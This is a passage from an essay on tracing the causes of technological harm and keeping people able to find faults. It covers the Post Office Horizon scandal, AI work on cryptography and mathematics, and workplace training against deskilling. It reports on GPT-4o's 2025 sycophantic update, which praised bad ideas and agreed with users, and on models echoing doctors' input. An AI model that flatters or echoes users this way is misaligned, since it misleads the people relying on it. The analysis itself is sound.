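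The law made the mistake harder to correct. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster could hardly produce that evidence, because Fujitsu held it.

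Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors and thousands of reports on individual faults. They could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010 staff from both companies met to discuss a fault that had affected dozens of branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could help branches blame Horizon for other shortfalls. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to the people convicted in its prosecutions.

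Many sub-postmasters remember Post Office staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. If true, that would have been good evidence against the sub-postmasters. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and a campaign led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, brought many more together. Bates and more than 500 others then sued the Post Office.

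An expert for the sub-postmasters finally got access to the error log and the fault reports through the lawsuit. He and the Post Office's expert went through possible faults one by one and set out where they agreed. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times, and that its original version was "not remotely robust".

This did not prove what had caused each shortfall, and by then many of the records that could have proved it no longer existed. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, ruling that the trials had been unfair because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew. The court did not need to find the fault behind each conviction. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024.

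Horizon is good evidence that an institution can blame people for a computer's errors for many years, even when engineers know about some of the errors. It is weaker evidence that dependence on technology destroys people's ability to find faults. Fujitsu's engineers could find faults and did, and many sub-postmasters noticed at once that something was wrong, but this knowledge didn't get through to the people making the decisions.

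### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when it had every record but still could not be sure of the cause. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

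OpenAI described the failure in two posts, the second titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before the release, the new version had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy in particular. OpenAI released the version because of the good test results and user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

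The user trial could not have revealed the problem, because people tend to like flattery. Testing more users or for longer would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was popular.

Withdrawing the update was a but-for test of the whole package, and it showed that the update was the cause. Finding out which part was responsible was harder, because the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspected that the ratings had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

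If so, testing each change separately would have missed the problem. To confirm this, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes. Covering every combination would require 16 versions for four changes and 1,024 for ten. The company offered its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish such an experiment.

The testers' unease was a valuable independent check, but its value is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. A company that stopped a release over every hunch would release very little, but it could still investigate hunches, for instance by asking the testers for examples and writing a new test based on them.

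### Whom do people blame?

Most people who hear about a failure never see the logs, so they judge from a short account of what happened. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied these judgements using an invented case in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose the method. In another, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In a third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. About 160 people each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

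| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People mainly held responsible whoever had decided to hack the accounts. When the user had chosen everything, they rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI, even though they thought the theft was about as likely to have happened without the user as without the AI. This suggests they were not simply applying the but-for test.

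In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. People then saw the human as more of a cause, even when the human did the same thing the AI had done in the original story. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, people rated the developer as a major cause too. This lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. Leaving the developer out of a news report could therefore make the user seem more responsible.

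The researchers told the participants who had decided what, but in real cases this is often in dispute. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame then tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and the company behind it.

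One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because of a control-room light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The nurse in the triage example is in a similar position, and the but-for test would make that position worse by ruling out both tools as causes.

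If people blame whoever they believe made the decision, that would explain both why the operators in Elish's cases were blamed and why Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed the AI more than the human. Courts thought of Horizon as a passive record of what sub-postmasters had done, so the sub-postmasters seemed to be the only people who could have caused a shortfall. A company that describes its AI as a mere aid to human judgement encourages people to blame its staff or customers. If it describes the AI as autonomous, they may blame the AI and overlook the company. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so we can't tell from them how often operators are blamed unfairly.

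Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose that institutions should study public blame instead of dismissing it. They agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, and that blaming one can let executives and engineers escape scrutiny. But they think the way people complain gives clues about what went wrong. If people say they have no idea how a system works, its makers may have explained it badly. If they say they can't overrule it, an institution may have given it too much authority. If they call a result unacceptable, the system may have broken a rule they expected it to follow.

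One example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved for elderly patients. They say the company knew that 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. That is a claim about what caused the denials, and an investigator could start to test it by checking how often reviewers departed from the algorithm and how long they spent on each case. An error rate based on appeals would not settle the question, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

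Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the type of complaint predicts the type of failure. People can sincerely blame a system that worked correctly, and in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, blame changed with the details of the story people had read. Complaints from people who used the system are probably better evidence than the opinions of people who read about it. The sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon could not say which fault had caused their shortfalls, and some of them may have been mistaken. But hundreds of people in separate branches made the same complaint about the same software, and anyone at the Post Office who counted those complaints would have had good reason to ask Fujitsu for its error log.

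## Could AI do the noticing and tracing instead?

Somebody at the Post Office could have read the thousands of fault reports on Horizon and compared them with the sub-postmasters' complaints. AI can do such reading quickly, without losing concentration after half an hour as Bainbridge's operators did. If it can also work out causes, people could lose much of their own skill and still be safer than before. This is probably the best reply to the five-premise argument. A patient who has been harmed wants to know why, and may not care whether a person or a machine finds the cause.

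### The numbers nobody could explain

In October 2026 an AI model at Anthropic solved a puzzle that people had failed to solve for more than 25 years. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to secure much of the web. For each curve, a hash function scrambles a number called a seed, and the result determines part of the curve. Nobody can reverse the scrambling in practice, so nobody could have picked a curve first and worked back to its seed.

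That left a loophole, because the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, had supplied the seeds without explaining them. If it had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and handed over one that gave a weak curve but looked as random as any other.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who offered a reward for the answer in 2023, wrote that an NSA employee called Jerry Solinas had apparently generated the seeds in 1997. Solinas recalled in 2015 that he had hashed a joke phrase, but he could not prove it and died in 2023, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). So people searched for the phrase. Failing to find it gave them little reason to doubt his story, because however many phrases they had tried, the next one might have been right.

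news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that Anthropic's researchers did not tell the model about the phrase. The model guessed that the original program had used a random number generator typical of the 1990s and compared 34 combinations of generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, as happens with lrand48, a generator that comes with the C programming language. Anthropic put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810. Even if that figure doesn't account for the 34 combinations, chance would produce such a match in at most about 1 in 170 searches.

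This was only a clue, but the model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on a computer's clock. Somebody had started the program for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate was the first to give a valid curve. All of this took the model less than half an hour.

Anyone can check the answer by starting the same generator at the same time and counting to candidate 1,842, which matches all 160 bits of the seed. Valsorda reproduced the result. If someone looked at 10,000 candidates from each of the generator's roughly 4.3 billion possible starting values, the chance of an accidental match with a given seed would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. Bainbridge thought people could not monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do, but people can check this answer without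 being as clever as the computer, because a wrong answer would fail a simple test.

The test shows where the seeds came from, but not what the NSA intended. A year has more than 31 million seconds, so somebody could have tried many starting times and kept one that gave a weak curve. But anyone who did that would have had a good reason to publish the recipe, because it looks innocent, and the NSA never did. Anthropic concludes that a deliberate backdoor is now much less likely. The seed of another curve, B-163, remains unexplained.

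### Could AI have caught thalidomide?

AI can also trace faults in software that people are using. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign*, an entry in the company's public ledger of flaws found by its models, describes a weakness in a free library that programs use to make digital signatures. These signatures need secret random numbers. On servers, the library failed to find a secure source of randomness and instead used an ordinary generator whose output an attacker might predict. Claude traced the weakness to a few lines of code, which a programmer can read to confirm the finding.

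AI can also help people find weaknesses before they cause harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the company used a model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Neither attack currently affects any system in use.

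In 1960, an AI system with complete medical records might have been able to raise the alarm about thalidomide after only five births. Suppose one pregnant woman in ten was taking the drug. If the first five mothers of babies with phocomelia had all taken it, the odds of a coincidence would be 1 in 100,000. Even if the system compared 1,000 equally common medicines, the chance that all five mothers had happened to take the same harmless one would be only about 1%.

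But no such records existed, so Lenz had to visit the families and collect the evidence himself. An AI system could have analysed his notes in seconds, but only after someone had made those visits.

### Claims that no quick test can settle

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in October 2026 when their models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some logic puzzles are for computers. Claims about what AI does to a population can't be checked this way.

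| Claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| lrand48 produced the seed of P-256 | Run the generator from the published starting time | Why the NSA used this method |
| The exponential time hypothesis is false | Run the Lean checker on the proof | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Faulty code makes secret numbers predictable | Read the code and try to predict the numbers | Whether an attacker has used the fault |
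| Chatbots make psychosis more common | Compare large groups of people for years | Whether the groups differed in some other way |

People still need to read machine-checked proofs carefully. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker result than its written paper. The weaker result still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, but a person has to read both statements to know that.

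The last row of the table is the hardest case. An AI system might suggest in an afternoon that a chatbot makes a rare illness 20% more common, but researchers could still need about 4.3 million people in each group to test that suggestion. AI could help them find natural experiments, but it cannot shorten the time the illness takes to appear.

Producing more suspicions can also make the testing harder. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 possible harms and 10 of them are real. Researchers test each one in a study that detects a real harm 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no harm. They will confirm about 8 real harms and 50 imaginary ones, so only about one in seven of the confirmed harms will be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would remove nearly all the imaginary harms, but each study would need almost three times as many people, or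 about 12 million in each group for the rare illness.

### Who checks the AI investigator?

An AI investigator may have the same blind spots as the system it is investigating. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 errors. A reviewer with no shared blind spots who catches 80% of them misses 200. If the reviewer is instead an AI that cannot detect half of the errors and catches 80% of the rest, it misses 600. The hospital would then learn of 400 errors instead of 800, so its AI would appear to make half as many as it would with the first reviewer.

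AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them as investigators helps less than it seems to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the exponential time hypothesis on the same day, 16 October, and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* calls their proofs almost identical. The similarity does no harm in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean verifies the steps without relying on either model. But if two models gave almost identical explanations for a rise in suicides, a health ministry might mistake them for two independent opinions.

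*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* lists falsifiability among the properties AI systems need to be trusted as sources of knowledge. An AI investigator would then have to give its answer in a form that others could prove wrong, as the Anthropic model did when it gave a date and a candidate number. The paper also warns that critical review by people could become obsolete, in which case only other AI systems would be left to test the answer.

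A company that uses its own AI to investigate its own products can also bias the results. Anthropic, for example, used its AI to look for harmful conversations with its chatbot. Even an honest company can choose questions, data and reviewers that suit it.

OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it picked reviewers for its claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, agreed to organise the review. They wrote that their involvement should not count as certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

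UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a mathematical advisory panel created by OpenAI recommended against choosing individuals for early access, because it worried about biased selection and about companies using the reviewers' reputations. The panel wanted companies to publish results for everyone, explain how they chose the problems, and pay for experts to analyse the answers. The same advice would suit a company that uses AI to investigate its own product, though patients' records and private chats are much harder to publish than proofs.

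### Finding faults faster than people fix them

After an investigator finds the cause of a problem, somebody still has to fix it. For free software, that is usually the maintainers, the people who look after the code.

In Anthropic's ledger entry on the signature library, Claude and an outside security firm both rated the flaw's severity "high", but the maintainer's rating is blank. The maintainer may have fixed the flaw without rating it, but Claude's diagnosis alone could not protect the library's users.

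Better AI investigators would not necessarily lead to more repairs. If AI reports 500 software flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 400 a month. If AI then finds flaws twice as fast, the backlog grows by 900 a month. AI can write repairs too, but somebody has to check that they don't break the programs that rely on the code.

The people who could act on a finding may also have reasons not to. The company that had to withdraw thalidomide, for example, was making money from it. An AI investigator might not have saved the sub-postmasters, because Fujitsu's engineers already knew about many of Horizon's faults.

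### Solving without understanding

Mathematicians are already arguing about what people lose when AI supplies the answers. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted it on his blog. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

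They argue that solving a famous problem used to nearly always require a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies publish solutions quickly and move on to the next problem, that work may not happen. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* gives the example of OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

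In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers agrees that there is a crisis but disagrees that understanding must come first for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers does agree that people learn by trying. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood that topic much better than he would have otherwise.

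Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters but thinks it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have rewarded people for doing the same for decades.

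The history of thalidomide partly supports Nguyen, since regulators could keep the drug away from pregnant women without knowing how it damaged embryos. But knowing how a drug causes harm can help people predict which other drugs will do the same.

The exponential time hypothesis is a useful test of the medallists' fear, because people soon understood the AI's refutation of it. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting switches to satisfy a list of rules that each involve at most three switches. It held that in the hardest cases, each extra switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor, however good the method. GeekWeek reports an Anthropic estimate that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis.

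Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before its release on 26 October. Within weeks, other researchers had built on the result:

- *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculated how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's method beats older ones. For one version of the problem, the paper cut the threshold from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to 2⁴²⁰, and explained why it is so high. Since 2⁴²⁰ has 127 digits, the method has no practical use yet.
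- Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that much of the work built on the hypothesis can rest on a weaker assumption from 1990. That assumption still rules out methods that take, for example, 2 to the power of *n*^0.99 steps for *n* switches.
- *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted a related assumption and reported two different proofs, both found with AI.

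People can therefore gain understanding from an answer that AI found first, with AI's help. But these researchers learned their subject before AI could solve such problems. Like the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants, they had done the work by hand. Their success does not show that students who grow up with AI solutions will manage the same.

### Which skills would people still need?

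People would have the least to do under Nguyen's view. They would still have to decide which questions matter, make sure that a test or formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and act on the answer. They could leave the solving to AI, much as they now leave timekeeping to atomic clocks.

If the medallists are right, that division of labour will not last, because people learn to ask good questions by struggling with problems themselves. Somebody who has never investigated an illness may not think to ask a mother about a sedative she took once. To preserve that skill, schools and employers would have to keep giving people problems that AI could solve faster.

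The reviewers of the refutation disagree about how much work will be left for people. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi says students should learn to use AI while developing their own judgement, and that a company's announcement cannot replace assessment by other researchers. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the idea, but expects AI to take over most of the solving. That would leave people to verify and explain, though perhaps only "until next year".

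For harm caused by AI, the skills people need depend on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. Someone who knows almost no cryptography can reproduce the seed of P-256. But to check a claim that a chatbot causes psychosis, a person has to recognise psychosis, choose a fair comparison group and consider whether doctors have started asking more patients about chatbots. Discovering the harm without AI takes mostly the same skills, so a health service that let its staff lose them would have to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

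## How can organisations keep people who can find faults?

Staff cannot realistically check everything an AI system produces. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and cannot stay alert to every output. An organisation that wants people who can find faults has to give them practice and test whether the practice works, as airlines have been trying to do for decades.

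### Pilots who still fly by hand

Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, according to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. That July, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of a runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow.

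Government auditors later visited nine airlines and found that the FAA did not know whether its advice had changed anything. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in. One examiner said that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test.

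Recent practice seems to matter. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The researchers could not assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

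Some skills also last longer than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still steer well, even if they seldom practised. But none of them ever practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

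The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and planted three instrument faults:

| Planted fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Strayed off altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

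Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many found the cause too late or not at all. The study had no comparison group of pilots who always flew by hand, so it cannot show that automation caused these failures.

Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better with these faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers only a few familiar failures. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also warns that well-known exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommends surprise exercises, such as a landing approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. It encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, but advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, that have no scientific support.

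This guidance is not binding, nor is similar encouragement from the European regulator, EASA. But US airlines must train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall.

Encouraging staff to practise may not achieve much by itself. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Some of them wrote that many airlines still discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers aboard, and that less experienced pilots practise least. Pilots also feared that flight-data monitoring would flag them for flying imprecisely. These are managers' impressions, but any employer that punishes staff for practising clumsily can expect them to avoid practising.

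### Where the comparison breaks down

Airlines have advantages that most users of AI lack. Simulators let pilots practise an engine failure safely. Pilots need licences, so a regulator can insist on training. Some errors are also easy to detect, such as flying 300 feet from the assigned altitude. A recruiter who supervises a screening program has no simulator or licence, and may never learn which rejected applicants would have done well. Radiologists are better placed, because they can practise on old scans where later tests have established the correct diagnosis.

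Pilots fly by hand mainly when automation has failed or they have switched it off. Catching plausible mistakes in AI that is still running is more like what pilots call monitoring, which airlines had done less to train for. Auditors read 19 simulator training plans, and only 5 mentioned monitoring specifically. FAA inspectors did not know how to assess it, apart from listening to what pilots called out to each other. The auditors asked for measures of monitoring skill, but the FAA agreed only to define pilots' monitoring duties.

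### Setting aside work without AI

The simplest measure is to have people do some of their work without AI, which gives them practice and lets their employer see how well they do. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested requiring a certain amount of such work. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, lung specialists from ten countries broadly supported measures against skill loss. These are opinions, and most of the lung specialists worked where AI was still rare.

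Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors did roughly half their colonoscopies without AI and still appeared to get worse, while Japanese doctors with a similar mix did not. An employer could start by having staff do one case in 20 without AI, and increase the share if unaided results declined. For a team with 10,000 cases a year, that would be 500 unaided cases, enough to measure a success rate of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. For one person with 25 unaided cases, the margin would be about 16 points, so the employer could measure the team's performance much more precisely than any individual's.

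A computer should choose the unaided cases at random. If staff choose them, they will probably pick easy ones, and their skills will look better than they are.

### Answering before the AI does

Staff can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives them practice on every case and creates a record of what they thought without help. It may also make them less likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. But it cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of this kind failed.

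When people are prompted to think, the wording of the prompt may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Those given prompts about the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" prompts missed the most, though the difference was modest.

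*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before answering with doctors who answered first. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

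Answering first also took more time. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added an average of 92 seconds per case.

The AI may have contributed to the lower scores because it tended to repeat what the doctors had told it, which they could easily mistake for confirmation. When the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

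*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other models. The researchers gave 21 versions of AI models a doctor's notes that left out the correct diagnosis, and told the models to do their own analysis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Hospitals can avoid the problem by having the AI record its own answer before it receives the doctor's.

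People may still abandon their first answer too readily. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists diagnosed cases alone and then reviewed the AI's suggestions. Their final answers matched the AI's more closely than those of six other doctors who had seen its suggestions from the start, although the two groups were similarly accurate. The groups were small and not randomised, so differences between the doctors may explain the result. But a hospital that kept only the final answers would lose the record of most of the disagreements it could learn from.

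### Planting errors

An organisation can estimate what share of an AI's errors a reviewer catches by planting errors in the AI's outputs and counting how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain a planted error, and catches 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If the same reviewer caught only 8 of 20 the following year, the drop could easily be due to chance. The organisation would need roughly 92 planted errors to narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way.

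The result can also help estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer also flagged 30 real errors, which are the only ones a manager would know about without the test. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewer missed about 20. The ends of the interval give totals of 38 and 77, so the reviewer could have missed between 8 and 47.

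But real errors may be harder to catch. One automated method for tracing failures did far better on planted errors than on natural ones. If the reviewer catches only 30% of real errors, then for every 30 caught, 70 are missed. People can also plant only the kinds of error they know about, so a high score doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches kinds that nobody has learned to recognise. Reusing real mistakes that were discovered later would make the test more realistic, but it would still leave out mistakes that were never discovered.

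Planting errors also affects how alert reviewers are. If the AI normally makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, adding 20 more is likely to keep a reviewer more alert. This helps the organisation while the test continues, but the detection rate may not apply to a department that doesn't plant errors. Managers also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every output would catch all 20 planted errors.

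The main danger is that a planted error reaches a patient or customer. The software has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct each one before anybody acts on it, which is easier with a report waiting for approval than with advice given during an operation. Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if their pay depends on their score.

In experiments with planted errors, such as those on radiologists and physicians, people missed many of the errors. These experiments did not test whether planting errors in everyday work makes people better at catching real ones.

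### Switching the AI off

In an AI-off drill, an organisation turns a system off for a few hours to see whether people can do the work without it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly expect human abilities to return once they withdraw an AI system. The paper is conceptual, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool affected its recruiters' judgement. But the accounting firm's experience fits the argument. While the firm still had the software, a one-day drill that included preparing a tax report might have revealed that nobody was recording depreciation differences.

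Drills slow work and can be dangerous in a busy hospital, so managers will want to hold them on quiet days and warn everyone beforehand. The best staff may then be on duty, with the old instructions open. One solution is to run a surprise drill on old cases, with no patient waiting for the result.

Switching a system off also tests only how people cope with a failure they know about. Casner and colleagues' faulty altimeter was a harder test because it kept giving plausible readings. A hospital could run a similar test by giving staff a set of old cases in which the AI's advice gets slightly worse halfway through. It could record who notices, who finds the cause, and how long each takes.

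### Work for beginners

Retiring experts need successors, but AI may take over the simple tasks beginners learn from. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that without hands-on experience, the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well.

Employers could keep some of this work for trainees even when AI can do it faster. The cancer-care staff suggested that younger doctors redo work AI has already done. This would be useful practice only if the AI's answer stayed hidden until they finished, since students who can copy answers tend to learn less. Airbus chose a similar order for A350 pilots, who fly by hand in their first simulator session and learn the automation later. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that people who perform ultrasound scans also learn to scan and interpret without AI, though it found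 no direct evidence that they are losing skills.

Employers will be tempted to skip training without AI, because beginners often gain most from using it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, trainee doctors working alone listed the correct diagnosis among their top four in about 31% of cases. Three trainees who used the AI did so in 72% to 76%. Trainees practising without AI would do worse work in the short run, and senior staff would have to correct it. A firm that pays for this training may also lose the trainee to a competitor that doesn't provide it.

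### Keeping a comparison group

An organisation also needs to know how people would have done without the AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a method that takes few resources, in which each clinician received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case.

This shows how much the AI helps its current users. To find out whether they have lost skill, an organisation also needs to compare them with similar people who have not used it. A hospital group could give the AI first to a randomly chosen half of its clinics, then test doctors from both halves without it a year later. The other clinics would miss any benefits in the meantime, and some staff might be as reluctant to work without AI as METR's programmers were.

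Staff can spoil a comparison without meaning to. In a German study of breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged a scan as normal before they chose which software to read it with. Some read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to the other software for the rest, so the scans without that tag were counted in the comparison group.

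Suppose the AI tags 600 of 1,000 scans as normal, and 9 of the 10 cancers are among the other 400. If every radiologist worked this way, the 600 scans would form the AI group and the 400 would form the comparison group. About 0.2% of the AI group would have cancer, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group, so the AI would seem to be missing cancers even if it missed none. The researchers learned about the habit by talking to radiologists and the software's maker, and changed their analysis. Having a computer assign each scan to a group before anyone saw the tag could have prevented the problem.

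### Which skills are worth the cost?

Keeping skills that people rarely use costs money, and practising them on patients can do harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* found that pathologists' odds of making a correct diagnosis were 2.31 times as high with AI as without it. If they were right 80% of the time without AI, they would be right about 90% of the time with it. A hospital that had them practise by diagnosing 500 cases a year without AI would then make about 50 more wrong diagnoses than if they had used it.

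This is a strong objection to sending out unaided diagnoses, but doctors can practise without doing so. If they answer first and the AI then checks the case before anyone treats the patient, the main drawback is the extra time, which at 92 seconds per case comes to about 13 hours for 500 cases. Patients might still get slightly worse care, since the doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial made somewhat worse final decisions. Practising on old cases avoids that risk and gives doctors immediate feedback, but it takes longer because none of the work helps treat the day's patients.

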